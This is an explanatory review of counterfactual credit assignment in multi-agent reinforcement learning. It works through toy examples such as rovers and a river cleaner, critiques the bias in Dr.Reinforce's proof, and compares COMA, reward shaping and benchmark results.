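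Cohen and colleagues isolated the first of these difficulties with a task without agents. A network had to compute the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with zeros as placeholders for any that were missing. An ordinary fully connected network learned more slowly the more placeholders there could be. When the placeholder was 0.4, it couldn't learn the task properly because it couldn't tell a missing number from a real one. A network with an attention layer, which accepts a varying number of inputs and so needs no placeholders, did much better.

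They then built MA-POCA, a version of COMA whose critic uses attention over only the agents currently present. They compared it with ordinary COMA, which used zeros for missing agents, and with PPO, which trained each agent on its own. They ran each method ten times in each of four games. In Dungeon Escape, the PPO agents won about half the time, by accidentally bumping into the green dragon, and their score fell as they learned to avoid it. COMA eventually found the best policy, but MA-POCA found it much faster and varied less between runs. The result was similar in Baton Pass, where agents create new teammates during the game.

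MA-POCA learned only slightly faster than COMA in the two games where no agents appear or disappear. Attention therefore seems to help a little in general, and the much larger gap in the other two games is good evidence that the placeholders themselves slow learning.

### Worlds that no model has seen

Dungeon Escape's critic at least gets data from teams with missing members, but most critics don't. *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control* (2021) points out that normally only the full team's reward is available. The rewards of smaller teams can be estimated by running extra simulations with agents left out or, as the paper proposes, by learning a model of the environment and simulating the smaller teams inside it. The learned model needs no extra runs in the real environment, but if all its data come from three rovers working together, its prediction for two rovers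 is an extrapolation that the data can't verify. The bar example avoids this problem because its formula can be evaluated directly, even for an impossible attendance figure.

The standard reply is to use a milder replacement that keeps the agent in place and changes its action to one it often takes. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, applies this to vehicles that choose a steering angle. There are infinitely many angles, and a critic's predictions are unreliable for those the vehicle has rarely tried. Huang's method, SAFE, therefore draws the replacement, called the default action, from the vehicle's own past actions, so the default changes as the vehicle's behaviour changes. Early in training, two of the vehicles mostly drove nearly straight, and their default actions were also mostly nearly straight. After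 100,000 episodes, both had shifted to steering left around the obstacles.

With three vehicles and two obstacles, SAFE's collision rate was 6.7%, while the five rival methods had rates of 76% or more. Most of that gap is weak evidence about default actions, because rivals designed for discrete actions were limited to coarse commands such as "left lane". In a fairer test that kept continuous steering and changed only the default, SAFE did better than versions that used a fixed steering angle of zero or the mean of 32 past actions.

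The mean action failed here, although it had succeeded in the bar. This may be because a vehicle that sometimes steers left and sometimes right has seldom steered at the angle in between, leaving the critic little data on that action. It is harder to explain why using one past action worked better than averaging the critic's predictions over 30 or more, since averaging ought to reduce noise. Huang attributes this to added bias, but the paper proves that a single sampled default adds no bias, and that proof should apply equally to an average of several. With only three runs per experiment, chance may have played a part.

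Even a perfectly accurate mild replacement measures something different from absence. Suppose rover 1 has learned to go to A every time. A default drawn from its own past behaviour sends it to A again, so its contribution is 0, even though deleting it would lower the team's score by 10. Zero is a reasonable figure for training, since there is nothing left to reinforce, but someone using it to decide which rover to repair first would put the one that brings in half the team's score last.

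## How long the agent is absent: delayed effects and reward shaping

The three rovers each choose once, and then the episode ends, so removing a rover for one step is the same as removing it for the whole episode. In longer tasks, an action may affect the reward many steps later, and an agent's contribution then depends on when its absence begins and how long it lasts.

Take a river and an apple tree. At step 1 one agent, the cleaner, can clean the river or do nothing. At step 2 its partner can pick an apple worth 1, but only if the river is clean. Nothing else earns a reward. Suppose the cleaner cleans and the partner picks the apple, so G is 1. The cleaner's contribution at each step is then:

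| How long the cleaner is absent | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For one step, counting only that step's reward | 0 | 0 |
| From that step on, counting all later rewards | 1 | 0 |
| From the start, counting each step's reward | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, removing the cleaner at step 1 changes nothing because that step has no reward, and removing it at step 2 changes nothing because the river is already clean. The two differences add up to 0, although there would have been no apple without the cleaner. If the cleaner is absent from step 1 on, the river stays dirty and the group loses 1, but if it leaves at step 2, the group loses nothing. The last row compares the run with one in which the cleaner never existed, so the missing apple shows up at step 2 and the total is 1.

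One-step differences are tempting because they need only the reward function and the recorded states.

### A baseline that is not harmless

Castellini and colleagues built a learning method, Dr.Reinforce, on one-step differences. At each step it subtracts the agent's average reward under its current policy from the shared reward, as in the Aristocrat Utility, and then sums these differences from that step to the end of the episode. They offer a proof that this has the same average effect on learning as the shared reward, with less noise, but the river is a counterexample.

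The proof concerns policy gradient methods, which adjust the numbers that define a policy. Suppose the cleaner cleans with probability p, and p is the number it adjusts. After each run, the method multiplies the cleaner's score by 1/p if it cleaned and by −1/(1 − p) if it didn't, and moves p in proportion to the result. Averaged over both actions, the push on p is

p × (score after cleaning)/p − (1 − p) × (score after idling)/(1 − p) = score after cleaning − score after idling

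If the score is G, this is exactly how fast the average G rises with p. Subtracting a baseline b from the score makes no difference on average as long as b is the same after both actions, because b − b = 0. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives the usual condition, that the baseline be a function of the current state. With several agents, it may also depend on the teammates' current actions. But if it includes anything the action affects, it generally biases the update, as *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns.

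Dr.Reinforce's baseline does include terms that depend on the agent's earlier actions. For the cleaner's choice at step 1, it includes the counterfactual term from step 2, which is 1 if the river is clean and 0 if it is dirty. The shared reward pushes p up by 1 − 0 = 1, and the baseline subtracts the same amount. The cleaner's score is 0 whatever it does, so it never learns to clean.

The problem gets worse if cleaning uses fuel that lowers the group's reward by 0.1. Cleaning still raises G from 0 to 0.9, but the one-step differences reflect only the fuel penalty. With p at 0.5, the average reward at step 1 is −0.05, so the cleaner scores −0.05 for cleaning and 0.05 for idling, and it learns to stop cleaning.

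The mistake is in one line of the proof, where Castellini and colleagues take the baseline outside the sum over the agent's current actions, as if it were the same for all of them, although it contains later states. In the 2022 journal version, they write out the probability of each later state given the current joint action, but still move the sum past it. They don't appear to have published a correction. They do acknowledge in the journal version that the baseline is biased when agents see only part of the environment, because an agent's later observations depend on its earlier actions, but later states depend on earlier actions in the same way when agents see everything.

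The result does hold if the episode ends after one action, as it does for the rovers. It also holds in longer tasks if the agent's action doesn't affect the later counterfactual terms. An example is a bar where last week's attendance doesn't affect this week's enjoyment.

Dr.Reinforce can still work well where the proof fails, provided that useful actions raise the reward quickly. In one of the gridworlds where it succeeded, the group's reward rises as soon as an agent moves closer to an uncovered landmark. It did less well on one map of the battle game StarCraft II, where only COMA, the method of Foerster and colleagues, got good results. Castellini and colleagues suspect that their agents took whatever action gave the most reward at each step, such as hitting an opponent, and that this loses the battle in the long run. The river example would lead us to expect the same.

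They also list three possible repairs for the bias they do concede. One is to average over a fixed policy instead of the current one, and another is to use the current policy but give it only what the agent has observed so far. Both leave later states in the baseline, so they still assign the cleaner a contribution of 0 in the river example. The third, reward shaping, does work in that example.

### Comparing long-run values

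COMA avoids the problem by comparing action values instead of rewards. The action value Q includes the later rewards expected to follow from an action. At step 1, Q is 1 if the cleaner cleans and 0 if it idles, assuming the partner always picks an available apple. With p at 0.5, the average Q is 0.5. Subtracting that average gives the cleaner a score of 0.5 for cleaning and −0.5 for idling. The push on p is therefore 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, which is the correct value.

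The subtraction is harmless here because the subtracted term is an average over the agent's current action and depends only on the current state and the teammates' current actions. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for a family of such averages, including those over several agents' actions at once.

The drawback is that the agents have to learn Q, which is harder than learning the reward. Castellini and colleagues chose to difference the reward for this reason. But the reward is easier to learn partly because it leaves out future effects, including the cleaner's contribution.

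### Paying in advance

An agent that learns from delayed rewards may need many episodes to connect the apple with the cleaning. Potential-based reward shaping speeds this up by paying part of the reward early. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. Whenever the environment moves from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

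F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Other kinds of bonus can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an experiment in which an agent had to ride a bicycle from one point to another and got a bonus for every step it stayed upright, and it learned to ride in circles. With potentials and no discounting, a full circle earns no net bonus, because the agent ends in the state where it began and the extra rewards cancel.

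The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Each state's potential is added when the agents enter the state and subtracted when they leave it. After T steps, the discounted extras add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return, and that term is fixed before any agent acts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. An agent that couldn't gain by changing its policy before shaping still can't, so the Nash equilibria stay the same.

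In the river example, suppose a clean river has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0, with no discounting. The agent that cleans the river immediately receives 0.5. At step 2 it receives 1 for the apple and loses 0.5 as the potential returns to 0, so its total is still 1. If the designer forgot to set the final potential to 0, the agent could keep the 0.5 when an episode ended with a clean river but no apple. Devlin and colleagues prevent this by sending all agents to an extra state with zero potential at the end of every episode.

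The guarantee covers only which joint policies are equilibria. Shaping can still change which of them the agents find, for better or worse.

### The counterfactual as a potential

A good potential normally requires someone who knows the problem. The first of Devlin and colleagues' two methods, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), does without that person by using the counterfactual term itself:

CaP reward = G + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ)

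Here G(s₋ᵢ) is the group's score in state s with agent i removed. An agent therefore gets more reward for bringing about states in which the others do well. Suppose the clean river scores 1 without the cleaner, because the partner can now get the apple alone. The cleaner then receives 1 when it cleans. At step 2 the apple adds 1 and the potential subtracts 1, leaving 0. The cleaner thus gets full credit at the moment it does the work. One-step differences subtract the same 1 at step 2 without having added it at step 1.

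CaP's shaping terms add up to a constant over an episode, so its total is as noisy as G. Any advantage over G must come from giving the agent reward at better times during the episode.

The second method, Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP), keeps the difference reward and adds a potential that a person has written:

DRiP reward = G − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

DRiP has the same equilibria as the difference reward alone, which may differ from G's equilibria. Devlin and colleagues cite a theorem that any extra reward not in potential form changes the best policy in some environment, and they conclude that difference rewards must alter the equilibria in some problems. This happens in the river example with the fuel cost. If the partner picks whenever it can, cleaning is better than idling under G but worse under the one-step difference.

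This doesn't contradict the proof that raising D raises G, because the one-step difference leaves in the clean river, which the cleaner's action affected.

### Hints on the beach and in the gridworld

Devlin and colleagues tested both methods on a version of the beach problem with 100 agents and five sections, each with an ideal attendance of seven. Half the agents started on one section and half on another, and episodes lasted either one step or five. The best arrangement has seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth.

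In the one-step version, averaged over 30 runs, local rewards did badly, G did better, and both the difference reward D and CaP beat G, though CaP did not beat D. DRiP reached the highest score and converged 23.8 times faster than D, where convergence meant ten episodes in a row within 5% of the final average.

That figure depends heavily on the hint. The potential gave each agent a bonus for standing on a particular section, with seven agents assigned to each of four sections and 72 to the middle one. This practically gave the agents the solution, and Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that it contains a great deal of information. They also tried worse hints. One encouraged every agent to go to the middle section, another spread the agents evenly, and a third drew them towards sections that were already slightly too full. The third hint lowered the final score with both G and D, even though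 shaping does not change the equilibria. But agents that combined this hint with D still did about as well as agents that combined G with its best hint.

In the five-step version, the detailed hint helped agents with the shared reward much less, and this time CaP outperformed it. This result is the better evidence for CaP, since CaP needed no hint. Combining the two methods by using CaP's potential in DRiP usually did worse than D alone. Devlin and colleagues attribute this to adding the same information twice, along with more noise.

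The second task was a gridworld with four agents and four points of interest. The agents started near the centre and the points lay near the corners. One point, chosen at random for each run, was worth 5 and the others were worth 1 each. An agent within two cells of a point earned the point's full value. Farther away, the value fell with the square of the distance, and it was zero beyond ten cells. Only the best observation of each point counted towards G. The hint was much weaker than in the first task, since it only encouraged agents to move away from the centre.

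Local rewards did as well as difference rewards on a 10 × 10 grid, and significantly better on a 100 × 100 grid where each action also had a 5% chance of failing. Devlin and colleagues attribute this to local rewards containing no noise from teammates, and to the agents seldom getting in each other's way, unlike in the beach problem. Distance probably matters too, because most of the large grid is more than ten squares from any point, so an agent there gets a difference reward of 0 for almost every move. When it does reach a point, it still gets nothing if a teammate has a better view, whereas a local reward would reinforce the visit.

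DRiP did best on both grids, and on the large one it scored 196% higher than D alone. D gave agents no reason to cross empty ground, so adding a simple hint to leave the centre made up for most of what it lacked.

### Absent for the whole episode

The remaining option in the river table is to remove the agent from the entire record. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, did this for rovers that collect tokens on a grid. A token disappears when a rover takes it and returns when the next episode begins. They calculated the difference between the total collected and what the other rovers would have collected on the same paths if one rover had never been there, then split this difference into a reward for each step.

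In their smallest example, two agents each make two moves. Agent 2 can go left and take a token worth 10, which agent 1 would otherwise reach one step later, or go right and take one worth 5. If agent 2 goes left, it receives 10 at the first step. At the second step it receives −10, because agent 1 would have picked up that token then if agent 2 were absent. Its total for going left is 0, compared with 5 for going right, so it goes right and the group collects 15 instead of 10.

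One-step differences would make the opposite error from the one in the river example. Removing agent 2 for only the second step doesn't bring back the token, which is already gone by then. Agent 2 would therefore keep its 10 and go on taking a token that its teammate was about to collect.

Tumer and Agogino ran larger tests with 40 rovers on 400 squares and 100 rovers on 1,024 squares. When the best tokens lay in one corner, rovers rewarded for their own tokens all headed there and did worse than rovers moving at random. Rovers with the shared reward did slightly better but learned slowly, and they fell further behind as the group grew. Computing each rover's reward by removing it from the whole episode worked very well. Replacing its moves with an average move worked almost perfectly, and with 100 rovers it was clearly better than removal, as in the bar problem.

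### When teammates react

Tumer and Agogino keep the other rovers on their recorded paths. If those paths were a reaction to the missing agent, this causes the same problem as with the followers of a deleted leader. Suppose the partner at the river digs up a root worth 0.6 instead of picking the apple whenever the river is dirty. Cleaning then raises G from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4. But the comparison keeps the partner on its recorded path to the tree, where it would find nothing without the cleaner, and therefore credits the cleaner with 1.

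If cleaning also subtracts 0.5 from G, the comparison favors the wrong action. The cleaner gets 0.5 for cleaning and 0 for idling, even though cleaning lowers G from 0.6 to 0.5. A fresh run without the cleaner, in which the partner digs, would give −0.1 for cleaning and 0 for idling. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting the outcome of a run without the agent is harmless if that outcome is independent of the actions the agent took. A fresh run meets this condition, but the partner's recorded path doesn't because it depends on what the cleaner did.

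A fresh run gives the right total but doesn't show how much of it came from the river and how much from the partner's change of plan. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *Agent-Specific Effects*. They start from the total counterfactual effect of an action, which is the expected outcome of the same run with that action changed, minus the actual outcome. They then consider a second run in which the action stays the same but selected teammates behave as they would have if it had changed. The agent-specific effect is the outcome of that run minus the actual outcome.

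Suppose the cleaner actually idled, and leave out the cost of cleaning:

| Run | River | Partner | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Dirty | Digs the root | 0.6 |
| The cleaner cleans | Clean | Goes to the tree | 1 |
| The cleaner idles, but the partner acts as if it had cleaned | Dirty | Goes to the tree | 0 |

The total effect of cleaning is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The effect through the partner is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, since walking to the tree is useless while the river is dirty. The remaining effect, through the river, is 1 − 0 = 1, and the two add up to the total, −0.6 + 1 = 0.4.

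The order of the comparisons matters. If the river became clean while the partner went on digging, G would stay at 0.6, so the effect through the river would seem to be 0. Adding that to −0.6 doesn't give the total, 0.4. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the environment's part as what would be lost if the teammates had changed their behaviour but the environment had not. It proves that, with this definition, the two parts always add up to the total.

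Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. In one run, the treatment failed after the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had chosen drugs that raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. About 46% of this effect came from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to assign blame. In this case, a clinician who couldn't have foreseen the AI's later responses would bear 73.5% of the blame.

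Reactions like these were common in the 2023 experiments. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined failed treatments and selected the alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly well, close to 40% of these had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician's behaviour alone. In those cases, a different recommendation would have helped mainly by prompting the clinician to act differently, but someone who looked only at the total effect might conclude that the AI had missed a better treatment.

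All these figures depend on an assumption that the records can't confirm. Each record shows only what followed the action taken, so two models of the patient can fit every record equally well and still give different predictions for another action. Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the possible outcomes have a known order and that a higher random draw never leads to a lower outcome. In a simpler simulation, where they knew the true answers, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates considerably worse.

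## Estimating an outcome that never happened

Learning agents face the same gap in their records at every step of training, because each step shows only what followed the actions they took. How a designer can fill the gap depends on what is available:

| What the designer has | Source of the counterfactual term | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for the reward | The formula, with another action put in | Covers only the immediate reward |
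| A simulator that can return to an earlier state | A second run with another action | At least one extra run per agent |
| A record of past steps | A learned model of the reward | Covers only the immediate reward, and may be wrong about untried actions |
| A record of past steps | A learned critic, which predicts all future reward | Harder to learn, and may be wrong about untried actions |

The bar problem belongs in the first row, so its counterfactual term took little computation. A simulator is the next best option, but many environments can't return to an earlier state. Foerster and colleagues give StarCraft as an example, because chance plays a large part in the game and it is hard to emulate. Some researchers build replayable environments instead, as in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026).

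Agents that cannot compute the counterfactual reward directly must estimate it from recorded experience. According to Castellini and colleagues, Proper and Tumer made an early attempt in 2012, using simple table-based functions to approximate the reward that a default action would have earned. Colby and colleagues (2014) gave each agent its own small model, which predicts the group's reward, G, from the state and that agent's action alone. The agent then receives the actual G minus the model's prediction for a default action.

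Leaving out the teammates' actions makes the model much easier to learn, but the model may then fail to remove noise from G. The three rovers choose at the same moment, so rover 2 can't infer from the state where the others are going. If its default action is a trip to B, its model can at best predict the average G for that trip. That average is the same in every episode, so subtracting it leaves all the noise in G. A local model removes noise only if the state helps predict what the teammates will do.

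### COMA, step by step

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) needs neither a simulator nor a default action. Each agent's policy is an actor network that takes in only what that agent has observed and done. During training, one central critic network takes in the full state and every agent's action and estimates Q, the expected return. After training, the designer discards the critic and the actors run without it.

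The critic learns from targets that combine the rewards of the next few steps with its own estimate of later rewards. Learning from its own estimates is called bootstrapping.

For each agent, COMA then computes a counterfactual baseline. It keeps the teammates' actions as they were and averages Q over the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by the agent's current policy:

b_i = Σ π_i(a′) Q(s, a′, a₋ᵢ)

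The agent's advantage is the estimated value of what it did minus this baseline:

A_i = Q(s, a) − b_i

This is the Aristocrat Utility with long-run value in place of immediate reward. Suppose rover 1 is at A and rover 3 is at B, and rover 2 goes to A half the time and to B and C a quarter of the time each. If the critic is accurate, the baseline is 0.5 × 16 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 20 = 17:

| Rover 2's choice | Probability | Q | Advantage |
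|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 16 | −1 |
| B | 0.25 | 16 | −1 |
| C | 0.25 | 20 | 3 |

A positive advantage makes the chosen action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Under the shared reward, all three choices would have had large positive scores.

A critic with a separate output for every joint action would need 27 outputs for three rovers and 59,049 for ten. Foerster and colleagues avoid this by feeding the teammates' actions into the network, which then needs only one output for each of the agent's own actions. For Rover 2, that means three outputs, and one pass through the network produces everything in the table. If an agent has too many actions to list, the designer can sample a few. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and uses a separate value for each of several objectives.

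The proof that the baseline leaves the average update unchanged uses the fact that an agent's probabilities always add up to 1. Writing ∇ for the rate of change as the policy's parameters change, the baseline's average contribution to the update, apart from its minus sign, is

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) × b = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0

Suppose a small adjustment to rover 2's policy raises the probability of C by 0.02 and lowers the probabilities of the other two actions by 0.01 each. The average Q then rises by 20 × 0.02 − 16 × 0.01 − 16 × 0.01 = 0.08. Subtracting b = 17 from every Q changes this gain by 17 × (0.02 − 0.01 − 0.01) = 0, so it is still 0.08. This works because b doesn't depend on which action rover 2 took.

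Foerster and colleagues then use a convergence result from single-agent learning. Under several conditions, including a critic that learns much faster than the policies change, the agents reach a point where no small adjustment to their policies raises the expected return. That point may not be the best one, so COMA's rovers could still miss a site that gives a reward only when two of them arrive together.

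### When the critic is wrong

The proof covers the baseline, but COMA takes both the baseline and the value it is subtracted from from the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic has rarely been trained on the combination of rover 1 at A, rover 2 at C and rover 3 at B, and estimates its value at 12 instead of 20. The baseline falls to 15. The advantage is now 1 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C, so rover 2 learns to avoid C, the site it should go to. The same small adjustment as before now seems to lower the average by 0.08. As rover 2 goes to C less often, there is less new data to correct the critic's estimate.

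The error comes entirely from the first term of the subtraction. If rover 2's score were the reward it actually received minus the faulty baseline of 15, its scores would be 1 at A, 1 at B and 5 at C. The adjustment would then be 5 × 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.08, which is correct. A faulty baseline makes the updates noisier but does not point them in the wrong direction on average.

Cohen and colleagues built their version of COMA, and MA-POCA, in roughly this way. The first half consists largely of observed rewards, and a separate network learns the baseline directly from the teammates' actions and observations and the agent's own observation. In their 2021 tests, both methods beat separately trained PPO agents on two ordinary cooperative games. The drawback is that, in a long task, observed rewards include noise from everything that happens later, and removing that noise is the main reason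 to have a critic.

A critic that gives noisier updates sometimes performs better. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares critics that use different information. A critic that uses both the state and the agents' histories gives the noisiest updates in theory, yet it performed exceptionally well. The paper's explanation is that a critic based on the state alone is biased, and one based on histories alone is usually less accurate.

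### What the baseline added in StarCraft

The original case for COMA rests on small StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as its weapons reached. Foerster and colleagues ran each method 35 times and included a version with a central critic but an ordinary baseline, which averages over everyone's actions instead of one agent's. The percentages of battles won in 2017 were:

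| Battle | Better of two independent critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

Replacing the ordinary baseline with the counterfactual one raised the win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points, which Foerster and colleagues call a strong sign that their baseline is crucial. But in three of the four battles, moving from independent critics to a central one made a bigger difference. In the battle with mixed units, a simple hand-written rule won 63% of the time, well ahead of COMA's average.

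### Learning the reward instead

Castellini and colleagues thought the critic was the weak point. Its targets include its own estimates, which keep changing, and the true Q-function also changes whenever any agent's policy does. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, therefore has no critic. It adds up one-step differences in a known reward function, which can give the wrong learning signal when actions have delayed effects.

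Dr.ReinforceR is the version for an unknown reward function. A network learns to predict the reward for each state and joint action, and its predictions supply the average:

D_i = r − Σ π_i(a′) R̂(s, a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here r is the observed reward and R̂ is the network's prediction. The network still has to predict rewards for every combination of actions, but its target is the reward the environment gave, which doesn't change as the agents learn. Because r is observed, network errors affect only the estimated term in the subtraction, where they do less harm.

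"Difference Rewards Policy Gradients" tested Dr.Reinforce, which uses exact rewards, and Dr.ReinforceR, which estimates them, on 10 × 10 grids with teams of three or more agents, repeating every experiment ten times. In the first task, rovers had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. The reward depended on the distance from each landmark to its nearest rover, with a penalty for collisions. With three rovers, COMA and Dr.ReinforceR both learned good policies. In larger teams both fell short of the best result, though Dr.ReinforceR outperformed COMA, Colby and colleagues' local models and the other learning methods. Dr.Reinforce did well at every team size.

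In the second task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. The team received a reward whenever the prey was within one cell of any predator. Dr.ReinforceR matched or came close to the version with exact rewards. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the shared reward. It also did worse than a method with a central critic and no counterfactual baseline.

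The comparison with independent learners is slightly unfair to COMA. Castellini and colleagues chose each method's learning rates with three agents, kept them for larger teams, and trained every method for the same number of episodes. The rate chosen for COMA's policies was a fifth of the independent learners' rate in the predator task and a tenth in the rover task, so COMA may have done worse partly because it needed more episodes. But the method with a central critic had the same learning rates as COMA in the predator task, so its lead is better evidence that the counterfactual subtraction itself did harm.

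Castellini and colleagues measured the error in the networks' predictions on two sets of data. One contained situations the trained agents encountered, and the other was sampled uniformly from all possible states and joint actions. The second set matters because the baseline uses values for actions the agents seldom take. They calculated the true rewards directly and estimated the true Q values by averaging the returns from 100 runs from each starting point.

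In the predator task, the reward network's errors stayed small on both sets as the team grew. In the rover task, its errors on the second set grew with the team, which fits its weaker results there. COMA's critic had larger errors, especially in the rover task, where they grew even in situations the agents had met in training. The critic mostly overestimated values in the rover task and underestimated them in the predator task.

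With more predators, though, COMA's critic became very accurate while the team performed badly. Castellini and colleagues suggest that the critic had converged to the values of a poor policy. For example, if the predators almost never find the prey, a critic that always predicts a return near zero will be nearly right but won't help them improve. So a low prediction error is weak evidence that a critic can guide learning.

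The kind of error also matters. Random errors added to the rewards in the counterfactual term mostly cancelled in the average when they were equally likely to be too high or too low. Setting some of the rewards to zero distorted the differences much more, particularly in the rover task, where almost every step has a nonzero reward.

### How much noise COMA leaves

Even a perfect critic doesn't remove all the noise. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out where the rest comes from, assuming that the critic's values are exact. They compare an agent that learns from the joint Q with one whose critic averages over its teammates' actions. The joint Q adds noise of at most

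(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where n is the number of agents, ε is the largest advantage any single action can have, and B limits how strongly one action can move the policy. With COMA's baseline the limit is (εB)² / (1 − γ²), which no longer grows with the team. For 27 agents that is a 26-fold reduction in the limit, though not necessarily in the noise itself.

What remains comes from the agent's own random choices. COMA weights each action by its probability, but a rare action moves the policy further when the agent does take it. The baseline with the least noise therefore weights each action by its probability times the squared size of the update it would cause. For the usual kind of policy over a list of actions, the weight is proportional to

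π(a) × (1 + Σ π(a′)² − 2π(a))

In Kuba and colleagues' example, an agent picks three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their values are 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal one is 43.7. For rover 2, the two baselines are 17 and 17.4. With the teammates' actions fixed, the variance of the update is:

| Baseline | Kuba and colleagues' example | Rover 2 |
|---|---|---|
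| None | 1,321 | 191 |
| COMA | 1,015 | 1.5 |
| Optimal | 673 | 1.4 |

COMA's baseline leaves about 50% more variance than the minimum in the first case, but hardly more than the minimum in the second. It is a poor choice mainly when a rarely chosen action is worth far more than the others. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action.

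They also tried the optimal baseline in training, with five runs per task. It improved COMA on three easy StarCraft maps. They didn't report COMA on harder maps because it did badly there. On one hard map, the optimal baseline raised the win rate of a multi-agent version of PPO from zero to 90%. The zero isn't a fair measure of PPO, because that version lacked PPO's usual way of estimating advantages, which the optimal baseline can't use.

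### Errors against noise

Kuba and colleagues' results also show that a faulty baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the optimal baseline. For rover 2 the multiplier is 0.625, so the faulty baseline of 15 adds 0.625 × 2.4² = 3.6 and brings the variance to 5.0. That is more than three times the variance with an accurate critic, but far below the 191 without a baseline. The faulty baseline would be worse than none only if it were below 0 or above 34.8. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves a condition under which a counterfactual term is guaranteed to do better than the shared reward alone.

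So only a very large error in the baseline would outweigh the noise that the baseline removes. But the bare shared reward is a weak comparison, because most current algorithms already subtract the average return from the current state. For the three rovers this average is a constant, and subtracting it also removes most of the 191. The counterfactual baseline additionally adjusts to what the teammates did, which reduced the noise in one rover's reward from 17.9 to 10.7 when all three rovers chose at random. This benefit should be greater in a larger team, although the critic then has more joint actions whose values it can get wrong.

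### Against MAPPO and value factorisation

COMA now has two main kinds of alternative. MAPPO, the usual multi-agent version of PPO, has a central critic that predicts the return from the state alone and doesn't compute a separate counterfactual for each agent. Value factorisation methods learn a value for each agent's action and combine these into a value for the whole group. In QMIX, for example, raising one agent's value never lowers the group's, so the agents can maximise the group's value by each picking their own highest-valued action.

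Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on fully cooperative tasks, with five runs each. They judged COMA one of the weakest overall. Some of the average returns, where higher is better, were:

| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 3 agents | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
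| Foraging, 7 agents | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents | 0.02 | 6.87 | 17.1 | 0.00 | 11.73 |
| Cooking in a cramped room | 0.20 | 286.8 | 280.0 | 0.00 | 86.67 |
| Covering landmarks, 5 agents | −2,003 | −2,313 | −1,910 | −2,531 | −1,801 |
| Covering landmarks, 8 agents | −6,249 | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,414 | −13,260 |

QPLEX is a more flexible relative of QMIX. MAA2C is the most informative comparison for COMA because both are actor-critic methods with a central critic, but MAA2C's critic predicts the return from the state without the agents' actions. The two took about as long to train. On the seven foraging tasks, COMA never scored above 0.03, while MAA2C scored above 0.5 on six. Value factorisation was also unreliable, because it often converged on poor policies as teams grew.

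COMA was competitive at covering landmarks, where agents earn more the closer they stay to them. It did worse in the foraging, warehouse and cooking tasks, where a reward comes only after a long or well-coordinated series of actions. In those tasks the critic has very few successes from which to learn what an untried action would have been worth, which probably explains much of COMA's poor performance.

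However, the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, because COMA differs from MAA2C in more than that baseline. COMA also ran on the default settings of a software library that accompanied *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). The researchers did little tuning, partly because preliminary tests had shown no significant differences.

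In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), COMA also failed on a different kind of task, in which agents must leave a key behind for teammates who can't tell that anyone left it for them. COMA collapsed persistently, and its baseline fluctuated widely before settling near zero. The paper suggests that the conflict between individual and collective rewards may be the cause.

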